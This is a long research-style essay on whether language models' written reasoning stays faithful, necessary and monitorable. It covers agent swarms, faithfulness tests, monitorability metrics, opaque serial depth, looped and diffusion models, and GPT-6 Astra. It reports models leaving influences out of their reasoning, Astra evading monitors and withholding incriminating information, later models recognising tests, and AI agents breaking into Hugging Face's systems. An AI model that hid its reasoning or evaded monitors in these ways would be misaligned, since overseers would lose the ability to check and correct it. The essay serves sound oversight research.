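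| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| BrowseComp, one agent with context management | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from the web) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm tests | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Kimi Team emphasises its swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, but a single agent gets 14.3 of those points by discarding its accumulated history when its context fills up. The swarm beats that agent by 3.5 points and may have used more computation in total. On WideSearch, the single agent had no context management, and a task that overflowed its context counted as a failure, so some of the swarm's 6.3-point gain probably also comes from avoiding such overflows. Moonshot designed its own tests to reward parallel work.

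The gain in speed is clearer. As the target score on WideSearch rose, the time the swarm needed to reach it fell from a third of the single agent's time to less than a quarter. This may matter more than a few points of accuracy to a user who would otherwise wait an hour. The speedup is at most indirect support for Christiano's forecast about context-hiding decomposition, since he was predicting better performance.

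### One model that designs a workflow for another

*FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the part of a system that divides the work, but its model, the small open Qwen3-8B, writes out the whole plan as a diagram. It starts with an empty diagram and adds, removes or rewords one step at a time. It can choose from 12 kinds of step, including planning, splitting the problem, writing code, testing, revising and combining answers. After each change, the software checks the diagram, runs what it can and returns any errors. Once Qwen3-8B marks the diagram as finished, a separate model, whose weights are never updated, carries it out.

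The training algorithm is a version of GRPO. The reward is

R = −1 + R_structure + [R_structure = 1] · R_answer

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The structure score depends on whether the workflow has a checking step, ends by formatting the answer, uses at least three different kinds of step, and includes a branch, a loop or parallel steps. The answer counts only if the workflow passes all four checks.

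Suppose each check is worth 0.25. A workflow that sends the question to one solver, formats its answer and gets it right passes only the formatting check and earns −0.75. An elaborate workflow that gets the question wrong earns 0, so training favors it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose this rule to stop the designer from taking shortcuts. Because the reward requires decomposition, their system doesn't test whether training on results alone would lead to it. When they removed the requirement for branches, loops or parallel steps, the trained designer still did better on average than a fixed workflow. The finished system also builds plain sequences for simple questions.

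With GPT-4o mini carrying out the workflows, the full system scored an average of 16.4 points higher across the benchmarks than GPT-4o mini answering directly. Without reinforcement learning, the same designer with the same set of steps gained only 6.0 points. This kind of comparison is a way to test Christiano's guess about end-to-end training, and here training contributed more than the untrained scaffold did. The steps that people had built also contributed, as increasing the number of available kinds from 4 to 14 raised the overall score by 11 points.

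Earlier attempts to train orchestrators had done less well. In tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues with the same model executing the tasks, AgentFlow, Router-R1 and Orchestrator averaged 82% to 83% on math and programming tasks like those used in training. AFlow, which searches for a good workflow without training a designer, averaged 85%, and *FlowSteer* averaged 89%. These tests aren't ideal evidence because a competing team ran them, but they suggest that learned delegation doesn't automatically beat search. Workflow-R1, another system from 2026, trains a model that can either call such steps or answer directly, which leaves it freer to answer a question without decomposing it.

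A designer trained with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and then frozen also worked with models it had never been paired with. It raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 87%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 61% to 77%. The stronger model gained fewer points, but both models made about 41% fewer errors, which goes against the idea that scaffolds always matter less as models improve. However, many of the benchmarks are old and consist of short questions, and a workflow calls the model several times, while the baseline answers directly.

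The designer's instructions worked with models it had not trained with, which suggests that it had not developed a private code that people couldn't read. Freezing the subagents in Kimi's swarm probably also keeps the messages readable, because the orchestrator has to write assignments that an unchanged model can follow. Kimi Team and Zhang, Liu and colleagues held these models fixed for practical reasons, not for readability. If developers find a stable way to train orchestrators and subagents together, this protection will disappear.

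The five questions from the beginning sort these systems as follows:

| System | Who chooses the split? | Do subtasks hide context? | Can a person read the steps? | Do readable steps do the work? | What does training reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | The model, after training | Not by design, as far as OpenAI's description goes | Users see citations and a summary | Open | Answers and reports, graded after completion |
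| Anthropic's research system | The lead model, under rules in its prompt | Yes | Yes, for engineers who record the runs | Reports carry the findings | No special reward for delegating; people adjust the prompts |
| Coding agent in a loop | The model, after training | Only when it calls a subagent | Commands and code, yes | Commands and code do; notes are open | Largely results, such as passing tests |
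| Kimi K2.5's swarm | The orchestrator, after training | Yes | Probably | Reports carry something | Results, with early bonuses for delegating |
| *FlowSteer* | The designer model, after training | Partly; each step sees what earlier steps pass on | Yes, as a diagram | Largely, by construction | Required structure, then the right answer |

### Why products are weak evidence about ability

A developer may choose a design because it is cheap or fast. Anthropic's research system uses 15 times as many tokens as a chat, so it makes sense only for valuable questions. Single agents may therefore be popular more because they are cheaper than because they perform better. Kimi's swarm finishes sooner than one agent, so it could be worth selling even if it were no more accurate.

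Cost also affects how much reasoning a model writes. Moonshot trained an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by alternating between two phases. In one, a correct answer to a problem the model usually solves earns a reward only if it fits within a token budget. In the other, only the ordinary length limit applies. Kimi Team reports that output fell by 25% to 30% with almost no loss in performance, and that repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. Perhaps the model never needed that text, or perhaps it now does the same work inside the network, but test scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Commercial pressure to save tokens creates the same incentive to plan internally that Habryka saw in rewards for short responses.

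Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic measured its 90.2% gain on an internal test, and Moonshot measured its 16.7-point gain on its own tasks. A company that spent a year training a single agent has little reason to publish a prompt that does almost as well as that agent.

Developers usually don't report designs that fail. Suppose 20 teams try a multi-agent design that makes no difference, and each team's measured gain has a typical random error of five points. The luckiest team will still measure a gain of about nine points on average. If only that team publishes, readers will think the design works. DeepSeek's account of why it gave up on rewarding intermediate steps is useful partly because such reports are rare.

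## Tests of whether the written reasoning does the work

Test scores alone can't show whether a model needs the reasoning it writes. To find out, researchers have to alter that reasoning, or stop the model from writing any, and see whether the answer changes.

### Readable, faithful and necessary

Readable reasoning may not be faithful to what caused the answer. It also isn't always necessary, since the model can sometimes get the answer without it.

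Suppose the official at the ministry mentions in passing that she expects drink sales to fall by about 25%. The agent assumes that shops pass on the whole tax, although the studies suggest 80%, multiplies 20% by 1.25 and reports 25%. It may well have needed the written arithmetic to produce an estimate. But the arithmetic doesn't show that the agent chose its assumption to match her figure, so the reasoning may be necessary but isn't faithful. Reasoning can also be faithful but unnecessary, as when a model writes out 17 × 24 exactly as it would have computed it internally.

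Deleting part of a finished chain of reasoning shows whether the answer depended on that part in that run. It doesn't show that the model needed it, because a model may use written steps even when it could reach the answer without them. To test whether the model needs written reasoning, researchers have to stop it from writing any.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic altered a model's finished chains of thought and had it answer from the altered versions. They cut some chains short and inserted mistakes into others. They also reworded chains to test whether particular phrasings carried information beyond their plain meaning, and replaced whole chains with equally long rows of dots to test whether extra tokens help by themselves.

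Rewording the reasoning made little difference, and replacing it with dots didn't help. The effect of cutting the reasoning short varied widely by task. The answer depended on the reasoning less than 10% of the time on some sets of multiple-choice questions, but about 60% of the time on algebra word problems. This dependence had little to do with how much the written reasoning improved accuracy, as we should expect if depending on the reasoning is different from needing it.

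These tests are harder to interpret for models trained to reason at length. If a researcher inserts a wrong number into the reasoning, such a model may write "wait", redo the step and reach the right answer. The unchanged answer suggests that it didn't depend on the written reasoning, even though the model corrected the error there. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because edited reasoning can confuse a model that would never have written it.

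### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning gave other reasons for the wrong answers. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed the pattern, and one mentioned it.

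Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Random variation can distort such figures. Suppose that on some questions a model picks B half the time and C half the time, whatever the prompt contains. If a researcher runs it once without the hint and once with it, it will move from B to C by chance on a quarter of those questions. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is then accurate, but the test marks it as unfaithful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released many of OpenAI's test sets together with a method called cross-fit filtering, which makes estimates less sensitive to these cases. Cross-fitting generally selects cases with one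 batch of data and measures them with another, so that the same chance result doesn't count twice.

Anthropic also found that with more outcome-based training, the share of hints that the model mentioned rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one exam and 41% on a harder one, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. This goes somewhat against Habryka's forecast of less faithful reasoning, though the reasoning never became reliably faithful.

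Models mentioned hints less often on the harder exam, but this need not contradict the idea that hard problems force a model to reason openly. Copying a professor's answer takes no effort however hard the question is, and what matters is how hard the hint is to use. In 2025, Google DeepMind and METR tested this with hints that a model could use only after working something out, for example by solving a calculation that gave the answer. The written reasoning then almost always showed the model using the hint. A model's failure to mention a simple hint is therefore weak evidence that it could carry out a long computation without writing it down.

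### What a monitor can learn from the text

Written reasoning that reveals the important facts may be enough for oversight, even if it is incomplete. Researchers call this property *monitorability* and measure it by giving the reasoning to a monitor, usually another model. According to Stanford AI Lab, such monitoring reached production about a year after the term first appeared in a paper.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, uses three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the prompt and asks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to work out which method the model used. In an outcome-property test, it has to detect some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The score is

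g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating programs and clears 80% of the honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags every program catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest programs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not meaningfully lower monitorability, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The business magazine Inc. Russia notes that the smaller model is easier to check but uses more computation, so a company with millions of requests has a reason to choose the larger one.

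### Making the model answer at once

The most direct test of necessity is to forbid any writing before the answer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has done this with math problems for several generations of models. He expressed the results as a time horizon, the time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes without a chain of thought. The best horizon had been doubling about every nine months. If that continued, it would have reached

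3.5 × 2^(12/9) ≈ 9 minutes

by November 2026. A few minutes of human work is a lot for a network to do without writing anything down. It is very little compared with what models do when they can write. As Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports, an OpenAI model began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics after an upgrade in its pretraining. When Google tested chain of thought in 2022, it was using school problems. No single benchmark covers this whole range, so the comparison is rough, but immediate answers have plainly not caught up at the frontier.

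Greenblatt also tried giving models more tokens without letting them write out any reasoning. He repeated the problem several times in the prompt, or added filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Opus 4.5's score on one set of problems rose from about 45% to 51%, while older models gained little or nothing. The Opus 4.5 result differs from Lanham's, in which filler dots did not improve accuracy.

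Filler can help because the network processes every token in parallel and can compute another partial result at each extra token. Attention in later layers can collect these results when the network produces the answer. But filler carries no results back to the bottom layer, so it adds parallel computation without adding serial depth, and the theorems of Li and colleagues still apply. In 2024, other researchers trained small transformers to use dots on problems that the models couldn't solve when answering immediately, but the models learned this only with specially designed supervision.

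The wording of the prompt may be a simpler explanation for the gain. Greenblatt told the models in the prompt that the filler would give them extra space to process the problem, and models are sensitive to how a request is worded. They might have treated this as a sign that the answer should be correct. One control would be to keep the same numbers but describe them as a distraction. If the gain survived, the extra tokens would explain it better than the wording.

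### Two facts in one step

Latent multi-hop questions test whether a model can link facts without writing down the intermediate answer. An example is "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon.

A model may correctly answer a question that requires linking two facts without actually linking them, because it has seen the question's subject and the answer together in some text. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues removed questions that were open to this shortcut. On about 80% of the remaining questions where the intermediate answer was a country, the best models could link the facts they knew, compared with 5% where it was a year. Another team that year taught models pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in separate documents. Models that had learned both facts failed to combine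 them when answering immediately, but succeeded when they could write the first one down.

The commenter who called Habryka's forecast largely falsified relied on results like these, and thought that models could not yet answer three-hop questions. That claim no longer holds. In early 2026, Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered about 60% of his two-hop questions and 34% of his three-hop questions.

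The model answered over 40% fewer questions correctly when a hop was added. If accuracy fell by the same proportion with each further hop, it would answer fewer than 1% of ten-hop questions correctly. A model that can write out its steps only needs to look up ten facts one after another. The results therefore refute the claim that transformers can't chain facts internally, but writing out the steps still has a large advantage on long chains.

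### Unfaithful on old questions, dependent on new ones

Christiano forecasts that reasoning will become less faithful at any fixed difficulty and that the gain from reasoning will grow. These forecasts can both come true. Suppose, hypothetically, that an older model can handle two serial steps without writing and 20 with it, while a newer model can handle six and 200. The newer model no longer needs writing for a five-step problem, but writing lets it solve much longer problems than the older model could.

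| | Question that needs 5 steps | Question that needs 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | Solves it only by writing | Can't solve it |
| Newer model | Can answer at once; any written steps are optional | Solves it only by writing |

In tests on addition problems, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their written steps at every level of difficulty. Each model also depended less on those steps for easier sums.

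Most agent work mixes questions that need written reasoning with questions that don't. An agent that needs long reasoning to find a fault in a program may need none to decide whether to delete a file, so an overseer can't infer from the hardest tasks a model can do how much of its reasoning will be visible in a particular decision. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's need to think aloud from its tendency to do so. On easy questions only the tendency keeps the reasoning visible, and training can change that tendency without making the model more capable. This is partly why they call monitorability fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions will affect it.

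### When the language itself changes

Reasoning can be necessary for the answer and still be hard to read. When DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. This suggests that mixing languages was slightly useful, or at least that suppressing it interfered with something useful.

A 2025 study by Arun Jose, an independent researcher, looked for similar changes in 14 reasoning models. All except the Claude models often produced reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then returned to clear prose for the answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. In other tests, OpenAI's o3 showed a milder version of this problem, using ordinary English words such as "disclaim" in senses that readers had to guess.

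Jose also forced a model to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, and accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it answer correctly. But when he sampled many answers to the same questions, the less legible chains were no more likely to be right. Removing any text from a chain might lower accuracy, so a fairer comparison would remove the same amount of legible text.

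The odd text may be an efficient shorthand, or it may be a by-product of outcome-based training, which reinforces the useless tokens in a successful attempt along with the useful ones. A monitor can safely ignore the text if it is a by-product, but will miss part of the computation if it is shorthand.

Developers counter this drift before releasing a model. Alibaba, for example, filtered incomprehensible text out of the worked examples it used to train its Qwen3 models before reinforcement learning. A released model's reasoning may therefore be readable more because of such filters than because of training on results. Christiano's forecast of superficially comprehensible steps is also more likely to come true when developers deliberately keep the steps readable.

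### OpenAI's study of November 2026

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find out which parts of a model's development affect its reasoning. It examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data that other models wrote. Inc. Russia reports that it covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

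The researchers measured monitorability indirectly in two ways. They tested how well a model performs without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability), since a model that can solve a task without writing may leave nothing for a monitor to read. They also tested how well a model can change its chain of thought on request (*controllability*).

For pretraining, the study uses *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

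log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. Free Press Journal gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that produced the mathematical results. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40% to 47%.

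OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Predicting the next line of a proof or a program often requires working something out, so a network that predicts text better has plausibly learned to do more in each forward pass. According to OpenAI, models could first use chain of thought productively at GPT-4's level of perplexity. Better pretraining after that point reduced how much of their reasoning models needed to write out.

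Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, which is how reliably a model follows instructions about its own reasoning. This partly reverses an earlier result. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 models and found that they followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning and additional post-training lowered controllability. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning had reduced it more than tenfold. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes tests from September with chains of about a thousand tokens, in which the rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

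So reinforcement learning has no fixed effect on controllability. The effect could depend on what the tasks reward, how long the training lasts and what the model learned beforehand. For instance, a model trained on many tasks that require it to follow detailed instructions might apply the same skill to its reasoning, although nobody intended that.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. A model that could answer without writing out its reasoning may still write all of it down, and being able to change its reasoning on request doesn't show that a model is inclined to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Some newer models can withhold relevant information from their reasoning in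 tests, and the AI commentator TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest release is better at this in some of those tests.

### How much end-to-end training is to blame

Habryka was right that models would come to do more of their reasoning internally, but he expected RLHF and end-to-end training to cause this. The November study instead connects no-CoT capability with better pretraining and with architecture. A developer who used no end-to-end training, and built every agent from prompted calls to a better base model, would still get a model that could do more without written reasoning.

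The order of events fits this explanation. OpenAI's perplexity chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. TheZvi infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of the company's progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If reinforcement learning were the main cause of opaque reasoning, monitorability should have clearly fallen by the end of that period, but OpenAI's December 2025 tests found no meaningful effect. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the decline that worried OpenAI came later in 2026.

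This is still only a correlation. OpenAI changed its data, architecture and reinforcement learning in the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the perplexity chart is partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI's statements about architecture are also hard to reconcile fully. In September, The Stack reported that the company was confident architectural changes had not caused the decline in GPT-6 Astra, but in its November study the company says that some such changes raise no-CoT capability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) treats capability and architecture as competing explanations that still need separate tests.

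A cleaner experiment would train copies of a weaker and a stronger base model with the same reinforcement learning. If the two models' immediate answers scored 20% and 40% before that training and 22% and 43% after it, better pretraining would add about 20 points and reinforcement learning two or three. Only a large developer could run this at full scale.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model write less without making the network more capable. Moonshot's token budgets for K2 Thinking did this directly, and Inc. Russia lists the wish to save computation among the reasons that reasoning has become less transparent. In such cases, the model writes less because the reward penalizes tokens. Outcome rewards without a length penalty made R1-Zero's reasoning longer.

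Developers could also reward reasoning for being informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that does so without a monitor or any labels. It rewards mutual information between the chain of thought Z and the model's output O, which for a given prompt is

I(Z; O) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, H(O) is two bits. H(O | Z) is then zero if the reasoning reveals which answer will follow, and still two bits if the reasoning is irrelevant.

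The researchers tried this procedure on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not been degraded, the procedure made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses. It doesn't show the model a particular monitor that the model could learn to satisfy. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that a training objective can't guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

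High mutual information doesn't mean the reasoning was necessary either. A chain of thought that consists only of "I will answer C" predicts the output perfectly but contains no computation. If a model always gives the same answer to an easy question, the output entropy H(O) is zero, so every possible chain for that prompt gets a reward of zero.

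## Architectures that keep more reasoning inside the network

OpenAI's November 2026 study lists architecture among the reasons newer models can do more without writing. A standard transformer has to put long reasoning into text because only a written token passes from its last layer back to its first. Engineers can remove that constraint by giving the network another way to carry results back.

### Three ways to reason without writing

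Before a model picks a token, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The token keeps very little of that information. In 2024, Shibo Hao and a team at Meta introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which feeds the hidden state back into the first layer in place of a token. The model can repeat this several times before it resumes generating tokens.

The Meta team trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written solutions. They gradually replaced the written steps with hidden states, starting with the first, and trained the model to predict the rest of the solution. With this method, called Coconut, the model scored about 34% on school math problems, compared with 43% for a written chain of thought and 17% for immediate answers. On a logic test that required searching through many linked facts, it scored 97%, compared with 78% for written reasoning.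 A hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, which helps in a search, whereas a token commits the model to one. Fabien Roger had expected that commitment to help, and the math scores are at least consistent with his view.

A *looped transformer* gets its recurrent depth by running some of its layers several times before it picks each token. Suppose a small model has four layers and runs the second and third three times. The computation goes through layer 1, three rounds of layers 2 and 3, and then layer 4, so its depth is

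1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8

although the model stores the weights of only four layers. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a larger version with two layers at the start, four in the loop and two at the end. With 32 rounds, its depth is 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132. More rounds improved its results on reasoning tests, and a user can choose the number of rounds after training. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more work between one token and the next.

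A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once. It starts from random tokens and revises the whole draft in a series of steps. In a report on the drinks tax, it might settle on "20%" in the last sentence and then change the earlier sentences to fit, whereas a standard model can't change what it has already written. If each draft is ordinary text, people can read the drafts, but some diffusion models also pass along numbers that have no obvious translation into words.

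### Measuring what happens between readable points

To compare such designs, we need a measure that doesn't depend on what an engineer calls a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a Google DeepMind paper, treat everything a model computes while it produces an answer as one large circuit of simple operations. They mark the points in the circuit that people can interpret, such as the input and each written token. Then

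opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(fᵤ)

where fᵤ is the function that computes u from the readable points before it. Depth(f) is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes f. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights in the network. Without this limit, a gigantic table of precomputed answers would make any network look shallow.

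Operations that can run in parallel count only once toward the depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a circuit can add four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last two, so the depth is three. Adding n numbers this way takes about log₂ n rounds, so a longer text makes a standard transformer only slightly deeper, even though attention adds up contributions from every token.

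Finding the shallowest circuit is probably infeasible for a real network, but any working circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. They also suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, are probably shallower than dense ones. But in later figures for Gemma 4, the mixture-of-experts version has a bound of 21,235, while a dense version with more weights has 13,750. Either the mixture-of-experts version is deeper or its bound is looser, so differences of this size between two models mean little, but a hundredfold difference would be significant.

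The harder problem is deciding which points count as readable. A researcher could test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at that point, or could look at what training has optimised it to do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, turn the second approach into a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. Under their rule, an output counts as readable if

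1. pretraining first taught the model to produce it as ordinary human material, such as text, code or images;
2. the developers have not added new kinds of output without such a meaning; and
3. they have not altered the model to read the output as some other kind of data.

The resulting measure is *NLS depth*, the longest chain of computation between outputs that pass this test. For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens, it is roughly

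L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072 has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer that writes its reasoning | One forward pass |
| Looped transformer that runs the whole network k times per token | About k forward passes |
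| Coconut with m hidden steps | About m forward passes |
| Text diffusion with k revisions, if the drafts are readable | About one forward pass |
| Text diffusion with k revisions, if they are not | About k forward passes |
| Model that reads and rewrites an unreadable memory across tasks | No fixed limit |

Among open models that reason in writing, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years because developers have mostly lengthened computations by letting models write more. A Coconut-style model that took 1,000 hidden steps would be 1,000 times as deep as one forward pass. The measure can mislead, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs a long series of very small operations, and the researchers attribute its resulting high score to a flaw in their definition rather than to the model.

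The same rule applies to groups of agents. If an orchestrator and a hundred subagents communicate in text, the system's opaque depth is that of a single forward pass. If they exchange hidden states, the longest chain of such exchanges counts toward that depth. A decomposed system could therefore become more opaque than a single agent that writes out its reasoning, even if every subagent were an ordinary transformer.

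### DiffusionGemma under two assumptions

How much reasoning Google's DiffusionGemma keeps inside the network depends on what counts as readable. The model revises a block of tokens up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the draft and, for each position, a *self-conditioning vector* that blends the candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At the position of the ministry's estimate, the vector might blend "20" and "25" while the draft contains only "25".

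Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared the model with the Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted it. If nobody can interpret what passes between revisions, the ratio of the two depths is

608,016 / 21,235 ≈ 28.6

If people can interpret it, the ratio is

23,571 / 21,235 ≈ 1.1

The larger ratio assumes all 48 revisions. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the ratio to between about seven and ten.

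To find out which assumption is better, the Google DeepMind team limited the vectors to either the eight most likely tokens at each position or tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Neither limit reduced scores on coding, math and science tests. The team then examined the tokens that passed each limit in replies to 800 real user prompts. With the probability limit, most were guesses at the final token in that position or a nearby one. The top eight included many arbitrary tokens, because by the late revisions the model usually gave its first choice such a high probability that the other seven meant little. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on monitorability tests like those OpenAI uses.

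This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does little hidden reasoning between drafts, but it doesn't show that every model of this kind would behave the same way. Engels and colleagues point out that their model's design pushes the vectors towards the representations of ordinary tokens, and that heavy outcome-based training might make the vectors more opaque. Reading every draft also doesn't explain why the model changed one into the next, since any token can influence any other at each revision.

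Redwood's rule classifies DiffusionGemma as a deep model because the vectors are not ordinary text. The rule describes how much a model with such a hidden channel could do, while the Google DeepMind result describes what one trained model does with it. A developer who wanted to guarantee the lower figure could deploy the limited version, which performed just as well.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

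OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. A model can thus become harder to monitor while behaving better in tests, although the test results are harder to trust if its reasoning reveals less.

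The Stack reports that an independent review also found a decline, with Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". But Astra still seems to need its written reasoning for hard work. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems, though it was improving.

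The overview doesn't discuss Astra's architecture. Two days before the overview came out, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes the claim to one anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. ("Neuralese" is a common name for reasoning in hidden states.) Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model used recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to his statement.

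In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) goes further and treats the looped design as fact. He reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm the design, but the article paraphrases the statement instead of quoting it. OpenAI has confirmed the fall in monitorability and given a limit on depth, but the claim about recurrence still depends mainly on an unnamed source. Kahn also writes that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language. That can't be right for Astra, since OpenAI tested its chain of thought.

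A factor of two is much smaller than the thousandfold increase that hidden reasoning could bring, but the comparison with GPT-4 may understate how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor, Sol. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100 units, Sol 70 and Astra 200, Pachocki's statement would be true and Astra would be almost three times as deep as Sol.

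How much that helps depends on the problem. Doubling the number of layers could take a network from about a thousand shuffles to a million in the puzzle about shuffled cups, but it allows only about twice as many steps of repeated squaring. Even a modest increase could let a model answer some questions without writing out its reasoning, but it couldn't replace a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens.

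Pachocki's figure did not satisfy the critics, because many of them worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on a common standard. Their concern makes particular sense for a looped model, because a developer who has the training method may only need to add more rounds to increase the depth. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, pointed to what companies stand to lose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

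OpenAI's position was that monitoring would probably become harder anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", as Kahn quotes Pachocki. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. This gives some support to his prediction but not to his explanation, because without depth figures for both models we can't tell whether architecture contributed to the further decline in monitorability. According to TheZvi, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) also reports more signs that the model recognises when it is in a test. TheZvi thinks that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage, at least for now.

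### Why architecture and training are separate causes

Architecture limits how much serial computation a network can do between pieces of readable text, and training determines how well it uses that computation and whether the text stays informative. A change to either alone can make the reasoning harder to follow.

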